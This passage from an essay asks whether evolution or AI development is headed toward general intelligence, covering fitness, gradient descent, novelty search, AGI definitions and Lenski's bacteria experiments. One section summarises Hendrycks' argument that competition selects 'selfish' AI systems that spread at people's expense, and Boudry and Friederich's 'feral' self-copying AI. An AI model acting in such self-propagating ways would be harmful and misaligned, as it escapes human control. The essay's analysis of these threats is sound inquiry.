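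Selection can lower a population's mean fitness. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, describes a population in which selfish individuals leave more offspring than their neighbours. Selection makes selfishness more common, so everyone has more selfish neighbours and mean fitness falls. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) concludes that variance in fitness causes change but not necessarily progress.

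### Cycles and losses

Selection can also return a population to an earlier state, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Sotala, 2023) takes an example from a textbook by Douglas Futuyma and Mark Kirkpatrick. Some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote, and kill bacteria that make neither. Once they are common, bacteria that make only the antidote do better, because they don't use resources to make the toxin. When the toxin has become rare, bacteria that make neither do better still. The population then lacks the antidote, so toxin producers can spread again.

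In a simple model, each strain's fitness is 1, plus a tenth of the population share of the strain it beats, minus a tenth of the share of the strain that beats it.

| Strain | Share | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin and antidote | 60% | 1.02 |
| Antidote only | 10% | 1.03 |
| Neither | 30% | 0.95 |

Mean fitness in this model is exactly 1 whatever the shares are. In Fisher's terms, selection raises mean fitness by about 0.0011 in the generation shown, and the change in competitors lowers it by the same amount. Selection favours some strains over others at every moment, but it produces no lasting change over a full cycle. The swings in the shares slowly grow in this version, so in a finite population one strain would eventually die out and end the cycle, unless mutation or migration brought it back.

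Such cases also complicate the view that a trait's function is explained by past selection, because the same toxin is sometimes useful and sometimes a waste of energy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Christie and colleagues raised this problem in 2022 and argued that it is widespread. Okasha replied that the problem may be less serious if populations usually settle into a stable balance. Justin Garson replied that a recent or partial contribution to fitness can be enough to explain why a trait is there.

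Selection can also simplify organisms. Fish in dark caves gain nothing from seeing, so mutations that damage their eyes no longer put them at a disadvantage, and smaller eyes may save energy. Many cave fish are now blind. Parasites can lose even more. Tapeworms have lost their guts, and myxozoans, microscopic relatives of jellyfish that mostly infect fish, have bodies that have shrunk to a few cells at some stages of life. Such organisms have become better suited to where they live, and their simplicity is not a failure to reach a goal.

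### Whether fitness is a target

A dispute about AI has raised the question of whether fitness is a goal that blind fish and apes share. A common argument is that evolution optimised people for genetic fitness but people use contraception, so an AI system trained for one purpose may end up pursuing another. Sotala disputes the first premise. He argues that selection acts on particular traits, which change with the circumstances, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours them.

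Sotala's main example is a person who breeds moths for a light colour, which depends on a gene with two versions. The breeder lets all of the light moths reproduce, but only three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each parent contributes 100 copies of the gene, every copy of the light version leaves 45 copies on average, and every copy of the dark version leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the two versions' fitnesses. But the breeder wanted light moths, and it would be odd to say that she was aiming for fitness. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting. In England, soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, and dark moths spread. When the air became cleaner, light ones returned.

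A commenter on Sotala's post replied that the breeder differs from the birds because the breeder chooses a colour and then arranges for moths of that colour to reproduce. In the wild, nobody chooses a colour, and whichever one helps moths to survive becomes common. Survival and reproduction therefore explain why selection changed direction, so they are better candidates than colour for what selection optimises. The biologist George Williams supports this view in *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, where he wrote that selection favours a gene "on one basis only", its average effectiveness in getting itself represented in future generations.

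The commenter is right that reproductive success is the common standard in both periods. But we can't use it to predict what a moth will look like without knowing the moth's surroundings. Fitness can also belong to different things, such as a chromosome or a whole organism. Okasha describes a variant of the X chromosome in one species of fruit fly that stops males from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. The males produce far fewer working sperm, yet the variant persists because it gets into a larger share of those that remain. Gardner notes that when relatives interact, organisms should appear designed to maximise inclusive fitness, which counts their effects on relatives as well as on themselves. So even if fitness is a target in some sense, selection for it doesn't favour one particular kind of organism. Losing the gut can increase fitness in tapeworms, and a larger brain can increase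 it in apes.

### Direction without a target

We can have reason to expect a particular end even if selection has no target, so the objection's last step does not follow. Neiblum makes a similar mistake in *Evolution or Progress?* when he argues that evolution has no direction because it has no goal. Rivers have no goal either, but we can predict their course from a good map. Gardner points out that selection always has a direction, towards traits that bring higher fitness under present conditions. That direction lasts if those conditions keep favouring the same trait.

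Competition between organisms can keep a trait changing in one direction even when the change lowers the population's mean fitness. In another example that Sotala takes from Futuyma and Kirkpatrick, some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. Taller plants spread until the whole population consists of trees, which put so much energy into their trunks that they produce less fruit than the bushes did. Height still increases because each plant does better if it is taller than the plants around it. The process stops when growing taller reduces a plant's reproduction more than the additional light increases it.

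Biologists call such contests arms races, and whether they have a lasting direction depends on which competitors beat which. A taller plant shades all shorter ones, including types that disappeared long ago, so each winner has to be taller than the last. The toxin-producing bacteria lose to a strain that loses to an earlier one, so the strains replace one another in a cycle. Predicting that an arms race will keep increasing intelligence would require evidence that more intelligent competitors keep winning and that the benefits continue to outweigh the disadvantages of a larger brain.

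Selection can also be steady because physical conditions are steady. Neiblum uses whales to show that evolution has no forward or reverse, since their distant ancestors had fins, later ancestors had legs, and whales have flippers. But that reversal happened when the animals returned to the water. While they stayed there, water resisted their movement in much the same way, so selection could keep favouring bodies that moved through it easily. The moths' surroundings, by contrast, changed twice within a couple of centuries.

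Finally, a problem may have only a few good solutions. Lineages that start far apart can then evolve similar designs, which biologists call convergence, so the outcome is robust.

Even when a problem has few solutions, a lineage may not find the best one. The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a landscape in which height stands for fitness. Selection moves a population uphill but can leave it on a low peak, because it would have to become less fit before it could reach a higher one. Wright thought that chance changes in small, partly isolated populations could carry some of them across the valley. As Frank explains, Fisher thought that changes in selection could do the same for large populations. Neither process ensures that a particular population will escape a low peak.

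Natural selection has no goal, so evolution was not aiming at intelligence, and a forecast cannot rely only on the fact that intelligence has increased. It may still be true that intelligence will keep increasing where selection continues to favour it and each step brings a net benefit, or that many different starting points lead to it. Those claims need evidence about the conditions and the available routes.

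## Search with a stated goal, and whether general intelligence is one

Natural selection cannot plan, but engineers can picture a machine that doesn't exist yet and try to build it. Several companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. The biological objection is therefore weaker when applied to technology. It still has some force, because people can want a result without knowing which steps lead to it, and because the procedures that train AI systems optimize for much narrower targets than the goals of the people who run them.

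### Testing designs before the world does

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought as "blind variation and selective retention". People come up with varied ideas, test them against some standard and keep the ones that pass. By "blind" he meant that nobody can know in advance whether a truly new idea will work, not that the ideas are random. Anyone who did know would be applying old knowledge rather than gaining new knowledge.

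Experts use what they know to narrow their guesses. A bridge designer, for example, considers only materials that might hold the load. Campbell accepted this, but argued that people first gained such knowledge through earlier trial and error. He also pointed out that many trials take place in a substitute for the real world, which he called vicarious, where mistakes do less harm. Someone who looks at a path before walking it can see an obstacle instead of tripping over it.

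The aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti applied this idea to his own field in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). The final test of an aircraft is whether it flies well and whether anyone buys it. Failing that test is expensive, so engineers first use vicarious selection, rejecting most designs through calculation and experiments on models. In one of Vincenti's cases, William Durand and Everett Lesley systematically varied the shape of model propellers and tested them in a wind tunnel at Stanford for about ten years from 1916.

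Engineers can use a wind tunnel to select a propeller for an aeroplane that nobody has built, which natural selection cannot do. But they can select only for what the tunnel measures, and air flows differently over a small model than over a full-sized aircraft. Even with a clear aim, engineers may not know which design will prove best. Vincenti later studied retractable landing gear, which reduces drag but adds weight and complexity. In the early 1930s Northrop kept fixed wheels with streamlined covers on some of its fast aircraft, a reasonable choice at the speeds of the time. Retraction became clearly better only as aircraft got faster.

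AI developers select vicariously too. They try ideas in small training runs before paying for a large one. Before customers use a model, developers test it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems.

### What training lowers

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers choose a loss, which is a score for how wrong its outputs are. Gradient descent then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

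new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope of the loss

Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 0 the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a step size of 0.1, *w* moves to 0.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 1.08 and the loss to 3.69. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, although each uses only the slope at the current point. Real networks have billions of parameters, and each step uses a small sample of the data, so the overall loss sometimes rises briefly.

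Gradient descent calculates a useful direction for every parameter at once, so unlike natural selection, it doesn't depend on lucky variations. But neither process looks ahead, so neither takes a worse result now in order to reach a better one later.

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the loss measures how well the model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 50% gives 0.69.

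This loss measures how well the model predicts the next token. It is different from the capabilities that appear while it falls, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem, and from the developers' aim, which is the only one of the three that can be directed at AGI.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives losses for several generations of models on one evaluation dataset. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could converse fluently. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in written steps. Below 0.8, the models developed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. These percentages don't indicate which abilities to expect, and Pachocki stresses that the abilities were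 not clear beforehand. He expects more abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), he says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

Capabilities can also improve while the pretraining loss stays almost the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the progress must have come from later stages of training. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have distorted that comparison. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov found that among open models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with the same pretraining loss, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose about 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did (95%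 confidence interval 35% to 75%).

Much of this improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results such as a correct answer or working code. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. Reinforcement learning has its own stated score, but that score counts successes on particular tasks. A developer could use a test of general intelligence as the score. Training would then raise the test result, but whether it also produced general intelligence would depend on how good the test was.

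So a forecast that the loss will keep falling supports a forecast of AGI only if the observed relationship between loss and capabilities continues to hold. That relationship has been strong so far, but nobody can yet derive it from theory.

### When aiming at a goal makes it harder to reach

Even when a goal is clear and easy to measure, moving towards it can be a poor way to get there. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this with simulated robots in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). A small neural network steered each robot through a maze, and an evolutionary program copied the more successful networks with random changes. In one version, success meant finishing as close as possible to the goal, measured in a straight line. In the other, called novelty search, it meant finishing far from where earlier robots had finished. Novelty search used the goal only to stop the program when a robot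 reached it.

In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while the search for closeness succeeded in three. In an easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while the search for closeness needed about 56,000.

The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal. Robots that entered one scored high, and the program discarded robots that started along the longer, correct route because they scored lower. Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive when it leads a search away from the solution like this. Novelty search didn't get stuck, because finishing in a dead end stops being new once several robots have done it. It kept the robots that turned into other corridors, and some of these became stepping stones, which are intermediate results that make the solution reachable even if they don't resemble it.

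In a later book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman argued that very ambitious goals usually have stepping stones of this kind. Engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio and telephony, for example, and ENIAC, an early electronic computer, later used about 18,000 of them. In AI, researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in a 2017 paper on translation, and chip makers had developed graphics processors mainly for video games. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites Sara Hooker's argument that the availability of such parallel hardware was key to the revival of neural networks in the 2010s.

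The maze result depended partly on the researchers' poor choice of progress measure. Distance along the corridors would have led robots to the goal much more reliably. The maze was also small and closed, so a search that kept reaching new places would eventually reach the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only about one run in twenty.

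Gradient descent on very large networks also rarely gets stuck as badly as the robots did. Deception is more likely in the choice of research direction. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, believes that language models are a dead end of this kind. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025), he says that researchers keep thinking they have found the path to AGI and then hit a wall. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence that language models had not hit one yet, but don't show how far the same methods can go.

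### Natural selection or domestication

Developers may also have less control over the direction of AI than their aims suggest. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will shape AI systems whatever any one developer wants. AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction), since companies build different models, reuse designs and data, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects this to produce "selfish" systems, meaning ones that behave in ways that help them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. A system that appears useful, or that people find hard to give up, may spread even if it harms them.

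People choose the models, but Hendrycks thinks a company's own wishes make little difference if competition forces it to choose the most competitive one. He writes that, on this view, nearly all industrial AI development is already natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion that this will make AI selfish, because dog breeding meets them too. Many breeds became gentle and obedient because breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. The selfishness common in nature comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" sometimes for any process that meets Lewontin's conditions and sometimes only for blind selection.

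Boudry and Friederich add that engineers use foresight both when they change a design and when they choose which designs to keep. Engineers who change an aircraft's design, for example, can partly predict the effect from the laws of physics. Boudry and Friederich consider control over selection more important than the ability to predict the effects of changes. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power would be feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous. Domesticated systems are not necessarily safe either, since an army could breed AI for attack just as people have bred fighting dogs.

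The disagreement is mostly about how freely the selectors can choose. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where safety improved under competition because passengers and regulators demanded it. They concede that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft and that engineers understand it less well, which could make it harder to regulate. But they note that people bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genes.

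People control AI's reproduction somewhat less directly than they did when Boudry and Friederich gave the example that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by itself. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI now says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. People still decide which models to train and release, so these models remain domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition. Even if AI systems took over those decisions, Boudry and Friederich would not call the process blind, because the systems could plan their own development.

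Neither side shows that selection will favour generality. Hendrycks predicts systems that spread well, and domestication produces whatever the breeders want. Breeders have produced greyhounds for racing and collies for herding, but no breed that is best at everything. Buyers of AI may similarly prefer a cheap specialised model for each job. But a company that can sell one model for thousands of uses avoids building thousands of models, so it has a commercial reason to pursue generality.

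### Whether AGI is one destination

Developers can aim at AGI only if they have a reasonably definite idea of it, and they often mean different things by the term. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports three assessments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the company was 70% to 80% of the way there. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought AGI had already arrived, but he was willing to count as AGI an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the belief that AGI is close came from misunderstanding what language models do.

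OpenAI has used at least two definitions. Its charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports of an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could meet one definition without meeting the other.

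Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think researchers should stop using AGI as their main goal. They argue that sharing the term makes people believe they agree when they don't, and lets them postpone deciding which kinds of generality they want and why. Vague goals also lead to weak experiments, because almost any result can count as progress. They also say that using AGI as the goal hides value judgements behind technical language, lets money and luck determine what researchers pursue, and excludes many communities and academic fields from the decision. They recommend many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

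They argue that a better definition wouldn't solve these problems, because the appeal of AGI lies in having one unifying goal, which conflicts with having many specific ones, and because the term would keep attracting hype however carefully researchers defined it. This is a reason not to organise research around AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI won't arrive, since many companies can pursue a vague goal energetically and produce very capable machines. If a forecast of AGI doesn't define the term, though, its supporters can avoid refutation by changing what they count.

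In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to make the term measurable. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Using a leading theory of human intelligence, they divide cognition into ten areas worth 10 points each, so a score of 100 means AGI.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
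| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in about two years, but neither model got any points for storing new long-term memories. Weighting the areas equally and adding the scores are both choices. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead treats general intelligence as being adequate in every area, and shows how the result changes with the formula. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. With a zero for memory storage, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero overall. The same test results can therefore show that AI went from a quarter of the way to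 more than halfway, or that it made no progress.

These scores are also out of date, since OpenAI has released much stronger models than GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the 2025 systems fail this definition because it requires parity in every area. The paper also notes that it is unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough, or whether the system has to act on its own.

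In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They also use ten abilities, but a different set, including attention, social cognition and knowledge of one's own thinking. They would report a profile across these abilities rather than a single total. So far they have illustrated this only with hypothetical systems, partly because several abilities lack good tests.

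The choice of human standard matters a great deal. A system above the median in all ten abilities would have a broader range of strengths than most people. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real proportion is higher, though still a minority.

Researchers can measure whether AI abilities are also correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calculated how much of the variation in models' scores on four benchmarks a single factor could explain. The figure was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, which suggests that they were improving along roughly one line. It was 64% for models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models specialised in reasoning. That could mean that AI progress has split into several directions, but the later figure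 comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun went further and denied that general intelligence exists. He said people seem general to themselves only because they don't notice what they can't do. He gave the example of chess, at which computers easily beat every human. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". In Hassabis's view, the brain is general because a system of its kind could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was also impressed that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

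LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that what a brain could learn with unlimited resources is irrelevant, because real brains have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every problem. For example, if every sequence of zeros and ones were equally likely, any method of predicting the next digit would be right half the time.

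Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent. The theorem rules out a machine that is best at all possible problems. But the real world has regularities, and a learner that exploits them can be good at a very wide range of real tasks. The theorem therefore has no bearing on whether a machine can match people at what people do.

Goldfeder and colleagues say a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject Hendrycks and colleagues' definition as inconsistent because it treats human abilities as general when they are not. That is mainly an objection to the name, since a machine would pass or fail the same tests under any name. Their own proposal is an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. This emphasises learning rather than existing skill, but people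 can disagree about what counts as "important" as much as about what counts as "general".

The dispute is therefore more about what to measure than about whether very capable machines are possible. A system could match an educated adult on every existing test and still learn new skills slowly, or it could learn quickly but know little at first.

### What a testable claim must specify

To test the claim that AGI is inevitable, we first need a definition of AGI. It should specify the tasks, the group of people to compare the AI with, the level it must reach, and how to combine the results. It should also specify whether the AI may use tools, how much it may cost to run, and whether it must learn new tasks by itself. The claim also needs a deadline, because a prediction that AGI will arrive "eventually" can never be proved false, and it needs to state the conditions under which it is supposed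 to hold.

Suppose someone predicts that, if yearly spending on AI research stays above its 2026 level, by the end of 2035 some AI system will beat the median adult in all ten of Burnell's abilities, on tests its developers haven't seen. If spending stays above that level and no system passes, the prediction is false. If spending falls below it, the prediction remains untested. If a system passes, the prediction is correct, but the outcome could still have been fragile or preventable, and there is only one history of AI to judge from.

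## Whether evolution would produce intelligence again

Biologists have only one history of life to study and can't rerun it, but they can repeat short stretches of evolution in the laboratory and compare lineages that faced the same problem independently. Both kinds of evidence help show whether evolution would be likely to produce intelligence again.

### Replaying life's tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some point in the past, erasing everything that happened afterwards, and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again, even in a million replays.

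Gould's main example was the Burgess Shale, a Canadian rock formation that preserves soft-bodied animals from just over 500 million years ago. Most of these kinds of animal later died out, but *Pikaia*, a small swimming creature, may have been an ancestor of all vertebrates. Gould thought survival had been more like a lottery than a contest, so in another run of evolution *Pikaia* might have died out and there would have been no vertebrates.

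*Replaying Life's Tape*, a 2006 paper by the philosopher John Beatty, distinguishes two claims in Gould's argument. The first is that evolution can lead from the same start to different ends, because mutations occur by chance and in different orders. The second is that the end depends on the start. Whales and fish both lack legs, for example, but whales still have small pelvic bones inherited from ancestors that walked.

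Gould sometimes imagined replaying the tape of life from an identical start and sometimes from a slightly altered one. In a later blog post, Beatty argued that altering the start is unnecessary because chance will soon produce small differences anyway.

The two claims need separate tests. Biologists can test the first by putting identical populations in identical conditions, and the second by putting different populations in the same conditions. Intelligence would be a robust outcome only if it usually evolved in both tests.

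### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, all from the same clone. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. Every 500 generations it freezes samples that researchers can later revive.

The populations have evolved alike in many ways. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that after more than 65,000 generations, all twelve had larger cells, grew faster and had much higher fitness than their ancestor. Different populations often had helpful mutations in the same genes, although the exact changes to the DNA were rarely the same.

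The liquid also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, or 15 years, some bacteria in one population began to use it, and that population later grew several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had begun to use citrate by generation 65,000.

The ability to use citrate could have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that might have happened in any population at any time, or earlier mutations might have prepared this population for the change. To find out which, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, revived frozen samples from different dates and let them evolve again. Their replays used 270 clones and produced 17 new citrate users, all from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation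 in an Experimental Population*, reports none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. Earlier mutations had therefore made the change more likely, though it was still very rare.

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) identified the mutations that let the bacteria grow on citrate in oxygen. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally off when oxygen is present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed one copy of the gene next to a switch that stays on in oxygen. The first citrate users grew very poorly on citrate, but further copies of the new arrangement improved their growth enough for them to take over the population.

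Competition also delayed the evolution of citrate use. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) found in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that citrate use would have been slightly helpful at the start, but bacteria that were getting better at using glucose would have outcompeted any that had it. Some of the glucose adaptations then made citrate use harmful. It became slightly helpful again only after further mutations, and by then competition had eased enough for weak citrate users to survive and improve.

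Other microbiologists think the experiment makes the trait look rarer than it is. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. They gave the bacteria citrate with little or no other food, and moved cultures to fresh liquid weekly, if at all, instead of daily. Some of the mutants came from Lenski's starting strain. They concluded that Lenski's conditions caused the long wait. The dispute continues in a 2025 letter from the same group, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, which points out that a researcher named Hall had obtained citrate users in 14 days in 1982.

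Both sets of results can be right. A bacterium that grows poorly on citrate gains very little in Lenski's flasks, where new glucose arrives every day, but it gains a great deal when citrate is almost the only food. Citrate use therefore evolves reliably only when selection for it is strong. The same could be true of intelligence, so its chances of evolving again would depend both on whether the necessary mutations are possible and on how often animals live in conditions that reward the first small steps.

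Researchers have also tested Beatty's second claim. Michael Travisano and colleagues took bacteria from all twelve populations after 2,000 generations and gave them a different sugar, maltose. The populations' fitness on maltose varied widely at first, but was nearly the same after another 1,000 generations. Selection had mostly erased the effect of their different histories, at least on fitness. Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 such studies and found that closely related populations tend to evolve in similar ways, but are more likely to respond differently the longer they have evolved apart.

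### The case from convergence

The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the Burgess Shale animals himself, came to the opposite conclusion from Gould. He argues that convergence is common enough to show that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (Conway Morris, 2010) includes the example of the rotating tail that many microbes use to swim, which evolved separately in bacteria and archaea, two very old groups of single-celled organisms.

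Image-forming eyes, the best-known example of repeated evolution, have evolved perhaps 40 times, according to an estimate cited in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025). A flat patch of light-sensitive cells can tell day from night. If the patch sinks into a cup, the animal can also tell where light is coming from. A narrower opening produces a dim image, and a lens makes it bright and sharp. Eyes have evolved so often because each change is useful immediately, so selection can favour it, and because the physics of light allows only a few ways to form an image.

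Humans and octopuses both have eyes with a single lens that focuses light on a retina, although their last common ancestor had at most very simple light detectors. The two eyes still differ in ways that reflect their histories. In humans the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot, while in octopuses they run behind the retina and cause none.

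Groups of species can also converge. Beatty describes a study by Jonathan Losos and colleagues of *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of these islands, yet each island has a short-legged species that creeps along twigs and a longer-legged one that runs on tree trunks and the ground.

Blount, Lenski and Losos accept that convergence is more common than most biologists once expected, but they point out that a list of examples is hard to interpret. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times in mammals, but nobody knows how many other predators faced the same conditions without evolving them. Elephants, chameleons and the platypus have no close counterparts. Even animals with the same way of life can evolve different adaptations. Woodpeckers get grubs out of wood with a hammering beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye, a lemur from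 Madagascar, uses chisel-like teeth and a long thin finger. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, but its birds did not evolve into anything much like the mammals found elsewhere.

Convergent lineages are also less independent than they look. Distantly related animals build their eyes with some of the same genes, inherited from a common ancestor. So the 40 origins of eyes are good evidence that animals with such genes will evolve eyes, but weaker evidence about life that began differently.

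### Unique and repeated innovations

In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (2006), the palaeobiologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 innovations that biologists had considered unique, such as the genetic code, sex and feathers, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. Most of the unique ones are more than half a billion years old, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*.

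Vermeij thinks that many of these old innovations look unique only because evidence of other origins has disappeared. He examined groups that had fairly recently evolved an innovation that arose more than once. Of the groups with a fossil record, between half and three-quarters contained five species or fewer. Small groups die out easily and may leave no trace after a billion years. He concluded that most important innovations would appear again if evolution were replayed, though at different times and in different forms.

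His explanation is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if early evolution really had been less repeatable. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (2015) contrasts his conclusion with work by Conte and colleagues, who found that the longer ago related species separated, the less likely they are to adapt through the same genes. The two findings are compatible if distant relatives often evolve the same adaptations through different genes.

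In a later study, Vermeij and Tracy Thomson listed 96 distinctive traits of molluscs, such as coiled shells. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks has Declined* reports that 46 of them appeared in the group's first 96 million years and the other 50 in the next 444 million. The rate fell from about one every two million years to one every nine million. Vermeij believes that evolution becomes more predictable over time, because later lineages increasingly repeat what others have already done.

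Vermeij argues that many of his 23 unique innovations may only seem unique because evidence of other instances has been lost. This explanation doesn't work well for human language, the exception on his list, because language is recent. If dozens of other lineages had evolved language in the past 50 million years, all trace of them would be less likely to have disappeared. Vermeij still thinks language would evolve again.

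### Separate origins of complex cognition

Several abilities that people associate with intelligence have evolved more than once. Crows and parrots are the clearest case. Their brains weigh between 1 and 25 grams, but *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) describes their cognitive abilities as equal to those of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived around 324 million years ago, and their forebrains have since developed very differently. The review lists four features that both evolved separately and that complex cognition may require:

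- many neurons that combine information from different sources
- an area that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning
- a dense supply of dopamine to the areas that combine information
- patterns of activity that support working memory

It is harder to tell how far the brains of birds and mammals evolved separately. The mammalian cortex is layered, while most of the corresponding part of a bird's brain, the pallium, consists of clusters of cells. In 2025 a team led by Fernando García-Moreno compared how sensory circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. The circuits do similar jobs, but their neurons form at different times and in different parts of the growing brain, which suggests that the circuits converged. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* (2026) summarizes recent comparisons of cell types, which found that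 birds and mammals have kept most of the same inhibitory neurons (those that quieten other cells), but that the main excitatory neurons of the pallium have diverged.

Bird and mammal brains are in some ways more alike than they once appeared. *Conscious birds* (2025) describes layers and columns like those of the cortex in the sensory areas of bird brains, though not in the rest of the pallium. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) explains that biologists still disagree about which parts of the pallium correspond across mammals, birds and reptiles. So birds and mammals probably evolved similar abilities separately, but partly from the same inherited cells.

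Octopuses are much more distant relatives. They solve problems and use tools, and they have about half a billion neurons, most of them in their arms. Mills and colleagues note that the last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm of little intelligence. Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, therefore evolved large nervous systems separately from vertebrates. But the worm probably already had neurons, so we can't use even this case to judge how likely neurons were to evolve.

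### Whether human technology has a parallel

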